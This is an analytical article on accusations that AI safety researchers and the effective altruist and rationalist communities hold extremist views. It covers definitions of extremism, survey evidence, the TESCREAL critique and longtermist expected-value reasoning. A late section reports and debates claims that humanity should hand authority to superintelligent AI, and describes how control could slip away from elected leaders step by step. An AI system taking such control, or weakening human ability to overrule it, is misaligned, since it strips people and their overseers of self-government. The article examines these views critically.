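# Accusations that AI safety researchers hold extremist views, and the evidence on who they are and what they believe

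## Who is accused, and what "extremist" means

AI safety researchers work on technical problems or policy to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Many entered the field through one of two older communities. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and its donors are a major source of money for AI safety. The rationalist community is a looser group centered on the website LessWrong and the blog Slate Star Codex, now Astral Codex Ten. Critics accuse these groups of different and partly incompatible kinds of extremism: racism and sympathy for the far right, left-wing activism, cultishness and violence, and a wish to see fewer humans or none. Judging any of these charges requires first deciding who belongs to the group and what makes a belief extreme.

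### Three groups that overlap

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. The rationalist community grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson from about 2006, and moved to LessWrong in 2009. Its members wanted to reason better about everything, and they discussed the danger from AI from the start. Effective altruism took shape a little later, largely in Oxford, among philosophers and charity evaluators whose first concern was global poverty.

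AI safety as an occupation is mostly younger than either. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists about 70 organisations doing technical work, all but 13 of which date from 2020 or later. It estimates that the field has roughly 600 full-time technical staff and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, compared with 400 in total in 2022. These numbers are rough because McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess for each organisation. One reader noticed that the new version had also raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the current count might be 50 to 100% too low. McAleese replied that he had added organisations and used a simpler model of how they grow.

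The estimates for effective altruism are older. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that surveys the movement, had 926 highly engaged respondents in 2019. It used proxies to work out what share of such people had answered, and estimated that there were about 2,300 highly engaged members and 6,500 active ones (range 4,700 to 10,000). *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity inside the movement, gave figures of 2,600 "committed" and 7,400 active members. Rationalists are the hardest to count, because anyone can read their blogs. Scott Alexander's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) drew on 5,975 readers of Astral Codex Ten, many of whom would presumably not call themselves rationalists.

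Evidence on the overlap between effective altruists and AI safety researchers is patchier still. In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers (people trying to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals intended for them) and about 250 effective altruists who did no technical alignment work. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that the effective altruists put more weight on compassion, while the researchers leaned towards liberty. The effective altruists also rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, but wrongly predicted that other effective altruists would favour AI risk. That ranking may not be stable, since AI risk and global poverty were rated highest in the movement's own, much larger survey at the end of 2024. Still, it would be a mistake to treat effective altruists and AI safety researchers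 as the same group.

AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum. A university researcher who never visits either site had little chance of taking part, so the alignment sample probably makes the field look closer to those two communities than it is. McAleese's list also suggests that the field extends beyond them, since it includes the European AI Office and the AI Now Institute, a research group better known for criticising the power of technology companies than for an interest in effective altruism.

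### Where critics and defenders draw the line

Venkatesh Rao, a blogger whose readership has overlapped with the rationalists' for nearly twenty years, treats the groups as one network. In *EA Safety*, an essay from September, Rao (2026) calls this network the "EA formation". He includes philanthropy, rationalism, AI safety, AI governance, parts of the AI industry and longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. He points out that the network has no formal membership, and he counts people as part of it if they have absorbed a recognisable set of ideas and methods and act on them.

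Rao counts insiders among his friends and thinks their stated aims are mostly good. But he objects that they reason about morality abstractly, with little observation, and feel a strong urge to act on their conclusions. He argues that they take care over whether an outcome's probability is 60% or 80% but seldom doubt the model behind the number, including its assumptions about what counts as value, which futures matter and who gets to set the priorities. This accusation of overconfidence, which their growing power makes more serious, is very different from an accusation of hatred.

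A wide boundary makes sense for Rao's purpose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants, creating a pipeline of people into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Someone tracing that influence would learn little by asking each person whether they identify as an effective altruist. Defenders are usually asking whether one person should be blamed for what another wrote, and a narrow boundary is fairer for that question. Critics can abuse the wide boundary by blaming many people for the worst email of someone they never met, and defenders can abuse the narrow one by disowning anyone who becomes embarrassing.

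Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, sorts the participants by worldview instead, but he is hard to classify himself. He discloses that he works at a centre for AI journalism that receives money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which he calls a major player in the story. His funding would place him inside the network, but under Rao's test his membership depends on what he believes. An earlier guide, ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, described the factions as fairly fluid and noted that insiders sometimes disagreed on basic definitions. Even "AI safety" had changed its meaning, having once referred to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing.

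How people alarmed about AI are grouped affects who gets blamed for violence. Introducing an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, Qureshi (2026) treats a Molotov cocktail thrown at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as an example of "AI populism", meaning anger at corporate elites. A writer who counted everyone alarmed about AI as one movement would blame safety researchers for the same attack.

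A critic estimating what share of the group is racist has to use the same definition of membership to count the racists and to count the whole group. If a blogger on the fringe counts as a member when he says something racist, then everyone as loosely attached as he is also counts, and the share has to be calculated from that much larger total.

### The accusations in outline

Critics who accuse these communities of racism and far-right sympathy say the communities tolerate or promote "human biodiversity", its adherents' name for the claim that races differ genetically in socially important traits. They also say the communities gave a hearing to neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement that grew online from about 2007. Some academic critics go further and trace the communities' own ideas, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL, to eugenics.

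Some critics make the opposite charge, that AI safety is a left-wing or "woke" project to bring technology under political control. This charge has grown louder since a backlash in September 2026.

Accusations of cultishness and violence are based partly on how some members live and partly on what they say about the stakes. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) reported that Yudkowsky said in TIME magazine that the danger might require destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

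The accusation of hostility to humanity comes in two versions. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, quoted in the magazine Prospect, said that people afraid of fast AI development have a "nihilistic wish" for fewer people, less energy and more suffering. Other critics say nearly the reverse, that AI safety people are too willing to hand society over to AI systems, or to accept machines as humanity's successors.

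Most AI safety researchers cannot be both far right and far left, but each charge could be true of a different minority. For that reason, and because a person can vote for the left while holding hereditarian views about race, a survey of party preference would not fully settle either charge. The cause's political allies don't settle the question either. A spokesman for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the cause had brought together Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders. Their support shows who finds the issue useful or alarming, but very little about the politics of the institute's staff.

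### What would make a belief extremist

In everyday speech, an extreme view is one far from the average, and the groups hold several views like that. The Seismic Foundation, which works on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below lost jobs and damage to relationships, so people who devote their lives to working on existential risk have unusual priorities. Scholars and governments generally require more than unusual views or priorities before they call someone an "extremist".

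Berger (2018), a scholar of extremist movements, calls people extremists only if they believe their own group can never succeed or survive without hostile action against another group, the "out-group". Hostile action ranges from verbal diminishment to discrimination to genocide, but the need for it must be unconditional. By this definition, demanding the arrest of all of a religion's adherents is extremist, but disapproving of the religion is not. Berger adds that people may differ over values without being extremists, and that societies may regulate behaviour even where the rules offend some group. He uses "violent extremism" as a separate category for people who believe that violence in particular is inseparable from their group's success.

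The UK government's *New definition of extremism* (2024) is guidance for departments deciding whom to fund or give a platform. It covers the promotion of an ideology based on "violence, hatred or intolerance" that aims to destroy other people's fundamental rights, to overturn liberal democracy, or to create a permissive environment for either. Holding a belief, whatever its substance, does not qualify. Officials should first consider intention and then look for a pattern of behaviour, with three instances in six months as a flexible guide. The previous definition was looser and covered "vocal or active opposition to our fundamental values", including democracy and tolerance, as quoted in *Protecting UK charities from abuse for extremist purposes* (2024) by the law firm Withers.

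Applying these definitions gives quite different results from ordinary usage. The belief that AI will probably kill everyone is unusual, but it involves no out-group and no call for hostility. A campaign to ban the training of larger models is an attempt to regulate behaviour, which is not extremist under either definition if the campaigners use lawful means. Yudkowsky's airstrike is a harder case because he was plainly contemplating violence. He wanted states to use it against a data centre that broke an international agreement. Force that depends on a violation is conditional, so it does not meet Berger's test, though a critic may reasonably worry about what a less careful reader would do with the same premises.

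The definitions matter most for accusations about race. A private belief in genetic differences between races would not meet the British definition, though a campaign to strip a race of its rights would meet both definitions. Critics of these communities mostly complain about conduct that falls between the two, such as inviting a speaker or keeping friendly company with someone. The British guidance's examples of extremist behaviour include giving an "uncritical platform" to people who have shown such behaviour, and consistently associating with them without challenging it. So an organisation could in principle fall under the definition even if none of its staff were racist, but only if its guests had themselves done what the guidance describes.

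### Four claims that one accusation can make

Someone who says "effective altruists are racist" may mean any of the following, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- Some effective altruists hold racist views. One authenticated email or signed essay is enough to prove this. It is also a weak claim, because among 7,000 people a view held by one in a hundred has 70 adherents.
- Racist views are more common among effective altruists than among other people. This takes a survey that put the same question, or a very similar one, to both.
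- Leaders or institutions promote racist views. Here the evidence is grants, invitations, hiring decisions and published statements, along with what the people in charge did once they knew. A survey of members cannot settle it, since a foundation with three trustees can pay for something that nearly all the members detest.
- The movement's shared ideas imply racism, whatever its members now think. This takes an argument, with premises that the members really accept and steps that really follow.

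Many arguments against effective altruism start from longtermism, but only about a quarter of the effective altruists in AE Studio's sample agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus. Even if an argument from longtermism is sound, it might apply in full to only a minority of effective altruists.

It is also easy to mistake proof of one of these claims for proof of another. A leaked email shows what its author thought, but a critic who wants to show that the movement promotes that view also needs to look at who receives its grants and invitations. A defender can't rebut the email with a survey average, because an average doesn't show what any one person thinks.

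### Reading the surveys

No one has a list of all effective altruists or rationalists to sample at random, so the surveys rely on people who choose to take part. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (Sleegers and Moss, 2024) invited anyone engaged with the community, "however loosely", but keen members are more likely to answer than less involved ones. If the unpleasant views are held mostly by less involved people, such a survey will miss some of them. It will also miss members who left in disgust.

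Even so, a self-selected survey can be a better guide than an impression formed from reading comments, because commenters are also self-selected and there are far fewer of them. Alexander had gathered from his blog's comments that his readers wanted very harsh punishments for crime. When he surveyed them, 86% wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter.

A percentage also needs a comparison group, another population that answered a similar question. Suppose 4% of effective altruists endorse some ugly statement. That is damning if 1% of other people endorse it, and rather reassuring if 12% do. The accused groups are young, male and highly educated compared with the general public, so a difference from the public may come from age or schooling rather than from the movement. Comparing them with graduates of the same age would answer a narrower but often more useful question.

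Careless answers are a particular problem for very small percentages. People misread the question, click the wrong box or make a joke. In *ACX Survey Results 2025*, 1.3% of respondents chose death as the penalty for a repeat shoplifter, though some of them may have been sincere. If 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question about a view that only three of them hold, and 2% of them tick boxes at random, about ten of those 20 random answers will be "yes". The survey will then show about 13 people in favour, also 1.3%, and about ten of them will have answered at random. The errors don't cancel out, because far more people can say "yes" by accident (997) than "no" (three). With more answer options, fewer random ticks would land on each, though people who are joking tend to pick the most outrageous one.

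## The argument that the ideas themselves are extreme

The best-known argument that these communities' ideas are extreme, however individual members behave, is a paper on the "TESCREAL bundle" by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, published in the journal First Monday in 2024. Gebru is a computer scientist who works on bias in algorithms. Torres is a philosopher who belonged to the longtermist movement for years before turning against it. Their paper mainly attacks the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. It includes AI safety researchers because Gebru and Torres think the wish to build AGI and the fear of it grew out of the same worldview.

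### From eugenics to AGI

The acronym stands for seven ideologies. The dates below come from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which explains the paper.

| Ideology | Central idea | Beginnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome human limits and eventually become "posthuman" | Word from 1957, movement from the late 1980s |
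| Extropianism | Intelligence, lifespan and growth can expand forever, guided by free markets | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon bring change too fast to comprehend | Word from 1991 |
| Cosmism (modern) | Posthumans and AIs should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel's manifesto, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important subjects to reason about | LessWrong, 2009 |
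| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation should guide efforts to do good | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
| Longtermism | Improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority | Oxford, late 2010s |

Torres explained in an online discussion, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, that the acronym began as shorthand because spelling out every influential person's connections had made the draft unmanageable. Torres gave the example of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describing him as a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects the singularity, is a close colleague of Goertzel and helped found longtermism. Torres added that Bostrom's institute in Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

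Gebru and Torres base their argument on the historical claim that all seven ideologies descend from eugenics. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that they divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century. Its supporters wanted to change a population over many generations by encouraging people with "desirable" traits to have more children and preventing the "unfit" from having any. California forcibly sterilised people under such a programme from 1909 until 1979. The second wave followed advances in genetic engineering and other technologies that might alter people within a single generation.

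Transhumanism links the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley named it in 1957, shortly before he became president of the British Eugenics Society. He hoped that the human species could "transcend itself" by controlling heredity. Gebru and Torres connect the other six ideologies to eugenics through transhumanism.

Their next premise, stated in the abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society republished, is that "as a result" of these roots, racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. As evidence, they point to statements by leading figures, approving citations of Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and IQ, and the communities' emphasis on intelligence. They also cite an account by Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, of an internal scoring system in which candidates lost points for an IQ of 100 and could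 gain them only for an IQ above 120.

Gebru and Torres also compare the bundle to a religion. They say its followers expect AGI to bring paradise if it shares human values and doom if it doesn't, and that many of them conclude the potential benefit is worth the risk. In their view, the belief in doom helps the people building AGI, because it gives them a reason why the right people must build it first.

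Critics cite funding to show that these beliefs have consequences. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Anthropic, the AI company that former OpenAI executives founded in 2021, raised $704 million within about a year. Of that, $500 million came from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, then effective altruism's most famous donor.

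Gebru and Torres object to AGI on engineering as well as ethical grounds. Engineers normally test a product against the job it is supposed to do, but Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can design adequate tests for AGI, because it is supposed to do any job and its promoters define it in incompatible ways. They give the example of Galactica, a model that Meta advertised for a wide range of scientific tasks and withdrew after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. AI development also harms other people, including Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of abuse for OpenAI's filters. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build well-defined systems for particular purposes instead. They add that presenting AGI as a safety problem lets companies describe themselves as protectors of humanity while escaping blame for the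 products they already sell.

Other writers have since applied the argument more directly to AI safety. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes AI ethics researchers who hold that these ideologies undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment work. *Whose Safety?* (2026) restates the claim that the AI safety movement is rooted in second-wave eugenics, and argues that the "humanity" the movement promises to liberate excludes Black and other marginalised people.

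### What the family tree can show

Huxley's place in the story and the overlap of people around Bostrom are hard to dispute, but a movement's ancestry is weak evidence about what its members believe now. Galton also developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, and statisticians use both every day without sharing his views on breeding. A suspicious ancestry is a good reason to look for inherited attitudes, but whether they are there depends on what living members say and do. The history alone therefore can't support the words "as a result" in the abstract.

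"Eugenics" also covers practices without the coercion that made the first wave monstrous. California's officials sterilised people against their will, whereas an adult who takes a drug in the hope of living to 150 coerces nobody. Torres is aware of this and calls transhumanism "liberal eugenics", but argues that a liberal programme would end up restricting freedom in practice. That could well be right, for instance if parents who declined to enhance their children came under heavy pressure, but it is a prediction that needs evidence about how such technologies would spread.

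Of the movements Torres traces to eugenics, effective altruism fits least well. It began with a focus on global poverty, and using evidence to help more people has no obvious connection with eugenics. Torres's better evidence is the influence of the philosopher Peter Singer, whose arguments inspired many effective altruists and who defended infanticide for some disabled babies in a 1980s book. But a critic would still have to show that effective altruists took this view from him along with his views on poverty.

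Some of the earliest objections came from the left. James Hughes, a sociologist and longtime transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh replied to Gebru and Torres in 2023, before First Monday published the paper, with an essay called *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They thought the bundle resembled a conspiracy theory and left a left-wing tradition of hopes for technology out of the history. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in Asterisk, Ozy Brennan asks whether the label tells us anything. Brennan treats the seven as a loosely connected group of beliefs and describes cosmism as a near-synonym of extropianism, which would leave fewer than seven distinct beliefs on the list.

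People in the bundle also want opposite things. The Extropians wanted free markets to steer the future, while Yudkowsky wants an international agreement against dangerous AI, backed by force. Jaiswal's summary lists Marc Andreessen, who wrote that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", among the rich men who hold these ideologies or share their vision of the future. So the paper groups him with Yudkowsky, who wants AI development to stop.

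Torres answers that the movement's two schools, "accelerationists" and "doomers", share a vision of digital minds, space colonies and immortality and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* supports this with a footnote from a 2024 report by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Nate Soares now runs. In the footnote, the institute affirms that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic". The essay argues that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop AI now only so that a controllable superintelligence can follow.

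This is a good reply about those two, since it shows that a campaigner for a ban may still hope for a posthuman future. But the bundle is still a poor guide to what people will do. If the same ideology leads one person to found an AGI company and another to try to outlaw AGI companies, a government can infer very little from it about which policy someone will support. Not everyone in AI safety hopes for a posthuman future, even a distant one. The paper concedes that many people working towards AGI don't subscribe to these worldviews, and there is no reason to expect the people who study how to contain it to be more uniform.

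*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the EA Forum, applies the critics' method to their own rhetoric about millenarianism, tracing it to theological and ideological debates of the early and middle twentieth century. But if a historical connection to Galton doesn't refute longtermism, this history doesn't refute Torres's criticism either.

The funding premise holds for Anthropic's early years. The $500 million from Bankman-Fried's companies was about 71% of what Anthropic raised in that period, and without it the company might have looked very different. For OpenAI, the amounts are evidence against the premise. Open Philanthropy's $30 million is 0.3% of the $10 billion that Microsoft reportedly invested in 2023, and Microsoft had a commercial reason to invest in a popular product, regardless of ideology. Some of the links are also weak. Globaia lists a $5.16 million Open Philanthropy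 grant under xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, although according to its own note the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, advises xAI. Hendrycks now accuses utilitarians at AI companies of endangering humanity.

The premise about testing may be the strongest in the paper, and it doesn't depend on the history. If nobody can adequately test an all-purpose system, that is true whatever its builders think of Galton. Many AI safety researchers would agree with the premise, and some want to halt development for that reason.

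### When the future outweighs the present

Another objection to longtermism doesn't depend on where its ideas came from. If future people matter as much as living ones, and there could be vastly more of them, then a slight improvement in their prospects might seem to justify doing something terrible today. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes a version of this charge against AI companies and investors, saying that longtermist ethics "justify present-day sacrifices" for a supposedly greater tomorrow. One of its examples, Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is "a form of murder", is a poor fit for longtermism because he was referring to deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, which kill people now.

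The charge comes from expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose that 10<sup>16</sup> people (ten thousand trillion) will live in the future if humanity avoids extinction. A government can pay for a health programme that is certain to save one million people, or for a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. The expected number of lives saved is

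- health programme: 1 × 1,000,000 = 1 million
- extinction project: 10<sup>−9</sup> × 10<sup>16</sup> = 10<sup>7</sup> = 10 million

The project comes out ten times better, even though it will almost certainly make no difference. Now suppose that carrying it out would also kill a million people. Subtracting them still leaves a gain of nine million expected lives, so somebody who did whatever had the highest expected value would go ahead. In general, if *N* is the number of future people, Δ*p* the increase in the chance that they get to exist, and *H* the number of people killed, the calculation approves of the killing whenever

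Δ*p* × *N* > *H*.

The left-hand side has no upper limit. Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10<sup>58</sup> digital people. If *N* is 10<sup>58</sup>, an increase in the chance of survival of about 8 × 10<sup>−49</sup>, which is too small for anyone ever to measure, would balance eight billion lives, roughly the number of people on Earth.

People do make this kind of argument. Gebru recalls that more than ten years ago, an acquaintance told her that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence made AI the most important problem, because so many people might live in the future. The acquaintance had just heard Thiel speak at an effective altruism conference. In 2019 the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill wrote that in evaluating actions we may ignore the effects in "the first 100 (or even 1,000) years". They were discussing how to rank actions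 by their consequences and did not propose killing anybody, but a reader could reasonably ask how their view accounts for people alive now.

Longtermists have several ways to deny that such a calculation could justify an atrocity. The simplest is to accept moral constraints, which are rules against killing or violating rights that hold even when breaking them would have better results. MacAskill accepted such constraints in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he also warned that calculations in favour of doing harm for the greater good are almost always mistaken in practice. Torres concedes that a person can be a longtermist without being a utilitarian, although utilitarianism has been hugely influential among longtermists.

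The protection a constraint gives depends on how firm it is. Many philosophers think that killing an innocent person is wrong but would be permissible to save a million others. A constraint that can be overridden at any fixed number gives no protection when 10<sup>58</sup> lives are at stake, so a longtermist needs one that can't be overridden for merely possible people, or at least not at such long odds. Constraints also give little protection against neglect. They forbid the government to kill a million people for the project, but they may well allow it to fund the project and let a million patients die. The charge of leaving people without help is milder, and it more often applies to a movement whose main activity is giving money away.

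A second reply appeals to moral uncertainty. Few people are sure that adding up lives is the whole of ethics, and a sensible person gives some weight to theories on which the killing is wrong. But the result depends on how one combines the theories. Suppose somebody has 10% confidence in the theory that counts future lives fully, and weighs each theory by its stakes. The ten million expected lives shrink to one million, which exactly balances the million deaths. But if the future population is a thousand times larger, the same person needs only 0.01% confidence for the sum to balance. Moral uncertainty then makes the problem worse, because a theory that hardly anyone believes can decide the outcome if its stakes are large enough. A better method for this purpose gives each theory influence in proportion to its plausibility, like seats in a parliament. A theory with a tenth of the seats could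 then justify some spending on the far future, but not the killing.

The last reply is to refuse to act on tiny probabilities. One could treat any chance below some threshold as zero, but that would mean ignoring a thousand risks that each fall below the threshold, even if together they were well worth worrying about. A more modest version is that we can't estimate such probabilities. If a project might lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion, it might also raise it by one in a billion, through some side effect nobody considered. When the error in an estimate is far larger than the estimate, we don't know whether the expected benefit is positive, while the million deaths are certain. This seems the most persuasive reply to the example above, partly because it works even for a strict utilitarian.

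It also matters less to AI safety than critics suppose, since most people worried about AI don't think the probability is tiny. Globaia's guide says that some leading figures put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 16 to 20% or more. For someone who thinks AI threatens everyone now alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million of eight billion people. That is a strong case for AI safety even if future people aren't counted. The estimates may not be good, though, and confidence in them can be dangerous. Someone who sincerely expects everyone to die soon may be tempted to break rules, and constraints are then the main thing stopping them.

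Torres gives another example of where aggregation leads. Yudkowsky once asked whether it would be better for one person to be tortured for 50 years or for an unimaginably large number of people to feel a barely noticeable irritation in the eye. On Torres's account, a good rationalist does the calculation and picks the torture. Defenders in effective altruism answer that academic ethics is full of repugnant thought experiments and that Torres is really objecting to analytic philosophy. They are right that posing such a question is normal. Accepting the repugnant answer goes further than posing the question, because these cases are meant to show what a theory commits its believers to. But nobody can bring about the choice Yudkowsky described, which involves more people than there are atoms, so choosing the torture is poor evidence that a person would harm anyone in real life.

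### Handing the future to AI

The newest version of the charge is that people in the field are too willing to let AI systems run society, or even replace us. The belief that AIs should succeed humanity, called successionism, has had admirers among technologists for at least a decade. In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for objecting to the idea. Tech Policy Press' *Digital eugenics and the extinction of humanity* connects successionism to the TESCREAL argument by calling the creation of a digital successor species a variant of transhumanism. The essay notes that Thiel is not a clear example, because he wants to improve his body and doesn't want to become a computer program that simulates him.

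The sharpest accusations now come from inside AI safety. In September 2026, Hendrycks warned in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. The arithmetic described earlier could lead to this view. Bostrom's 10<sup>58</sup> future people are digital. Someone who adds up happiness no matter whose it is, and who thinks AIs can be happy, may conclude that losing eight billion humans barely changes the total. The earlier objections all apply, and a further one is that nobody knows whether such systems would feel anything.

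Williams (2026) made a broader complaint in the same magazine, AI Frontiers, in November. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* argues that effective altruists are too entangled with the AI industry and too ready to let AI systems inherit the future, and that humanists should lead instead. The complaint about industry ties has support within the movement. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, on the EA Forum, argues that safety organisations that depend on wealth from Anthropic will find it harder to say that Anthropic should be constrained, even if everybody involved is honest. The money will tend to go to groups whose work is compatible with the company's plans, and not to groups that want it to slow down or stop. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, expects the IPO to bring billions more into the movement.

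A financial conflict of interest of this kind could discourage people from criticizing Anthropic, but it would not make them want AI to govern. Williams's second complaint therefore needs evidence about what they believe.

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios scoop of 25 November, Mills (2026) reported a consensus among "some employees" of Anthropic that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep control. She cited people familiar with internal discussions. She also described an old slide, made public in litigation, that presented Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

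Their reasoning, as Mills presents it, starts from examples like self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars crash less often than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive less. If AI can also cure diseases and prevent disasters better than anyone, they argue, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. The argument is weakest where it moves from driving to government. Nearly everyone agrees on what a good driver does, so it's possible to show that a machine drives better, but people disagree about what a government should try to achieve. Even if a system is superb at reaching goals, that doesn't give it the right to choose them.

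Most of the people who objected publicly work for Anthropic's competitors. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that we shouldn't be okay with a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* quoted Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had said earlier in the year that anyone who wanted a "loving ensouled machine God" to watch over humanity should vote for Anthropic. These men may be sincere, but they gain if the public comes to see Anthropic as the company that wants to put a machine in charge.

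Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the expectation of a handover is "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", and added, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." The difference between predicting a handover and supporting one matters for judging the field. Somebody who predicts that AI will take control may regard it as the worst thing that could happen, and many people work on AI safety because they make that prediction. Musk, for example, expects humans to become "like pet Labradors", and wants to connect brains to computers so that humans keep an advantage. Neither Ball nor Mills says how many people are on each side, which only surveys could show.

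Only one of the remarks Mills collected by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, plainly favours giving AI control of something important. In February 2026 he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over". He has also said that there will be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they decide worse. His November 2024 remark that AI systems would become the leaders of scientific projects and order humans around was a prediction. He said that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy, but only if adversaries deploy them first. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes, as one possible future, an economy in which AI systems hand out resources according to what they think makes sense to reward, and says that their judgements could derive from human values.

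Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if an autocrat did decide faster. He thought Axios had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it carry out a single task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also wanted meaningful human supervision when AI helps build the next generation of AI.

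Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his previous remarks on the subject. According to Castro, he did cite earlier essays and interviews, but only ones in which he had argued for democratic oversight. Amodei also accused rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" as slogans while building much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft and himself a rival, agreed with that criticism, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026).

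On the evidence Mills presents, Amodei favours delegating some high-stakes decisions but not giving up self-government, so "surrendering free will" describes his position poorly. Mills has reported that some of his employees go further, and Amodei's denial can't show that they don't. But people who work at Anthropic aren't necessarily AI safety researchers or effective altruists, so even an exact count of those employees wouldn't show how common such views are in the wider field.

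Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is also less clear than he made it sound. Deciding who receives which resources is a large part of what governments do, and his own essay imagined AI systems doing it. A country could also hand over its tax assessments, hospital admissions and military planning one at a time, each for a good reason, and find that its elected leaders no longer understood enough to overrule the AI systems. This could happen without anyone favouring such a handover. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears something like this more than he fears killer robots. Voters' ability to take the decisions back would matter more than how the first one was described.

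## Documents and events behind the accusation of racism

Critics who accuse these communities of racism also cite what particular people have written and whom they have invited to speak. They most often mention the neoreactionaries who gathered around LessWrong, an email attributed to Scott Alexander, an email by Nick Bostrom, and the Manifest conference. David Thorstad, a philosopher who writes the blog Reflective Altruism, has documented the subject most fully.

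Most of the cases involve human biodiversity (HBD), the belief that genes explain part of the gaps in average IQ scores between racial groups. There is no good genetic evidence for this belief. Psychologists broadly agree that Black Americans score lower on IQ tests, on average, than white Americans, but a person can accept the test scores and reject HBD. Several of the arguments below depend on which of the two a person had endorsed.

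### Neoreactionaries around LessWrong

In 2007 Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who wrote as Mencius Moldbug, began the blog that launched neoreaction. He wanted to replace democracy with a state run like a company, under a chief executive whom voters couldn't remove. Yarvin had no role in AI safety, but he commented on Overcoming Bias and debated Robin Hanson in public in 2010. A few years later, some people who knew each other from LessWrong started a neoreactionary blog called More Right. Its best-known writer, Michael Anissimov, had been media director at Yudkowsky's institute. So at least one neoreactionary had worked for an AI safety organisation, though not in research.

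After TechCrunch wrote about the connection in November 2013, Yudkowsky replied that More Right was not an "acknowledged offspring" of LessWrong, and that his own site was "explicitly pro-Enlightenment". In 2013 Alexander published a long summary of neoreactionary ideas, written to make them sound as convincing as he could, and later that year an even longer rebuttal. Thorstad, otherwise a severe critic of Alexander, counts the rebuttal among the best-known criticisms of neoreaction.

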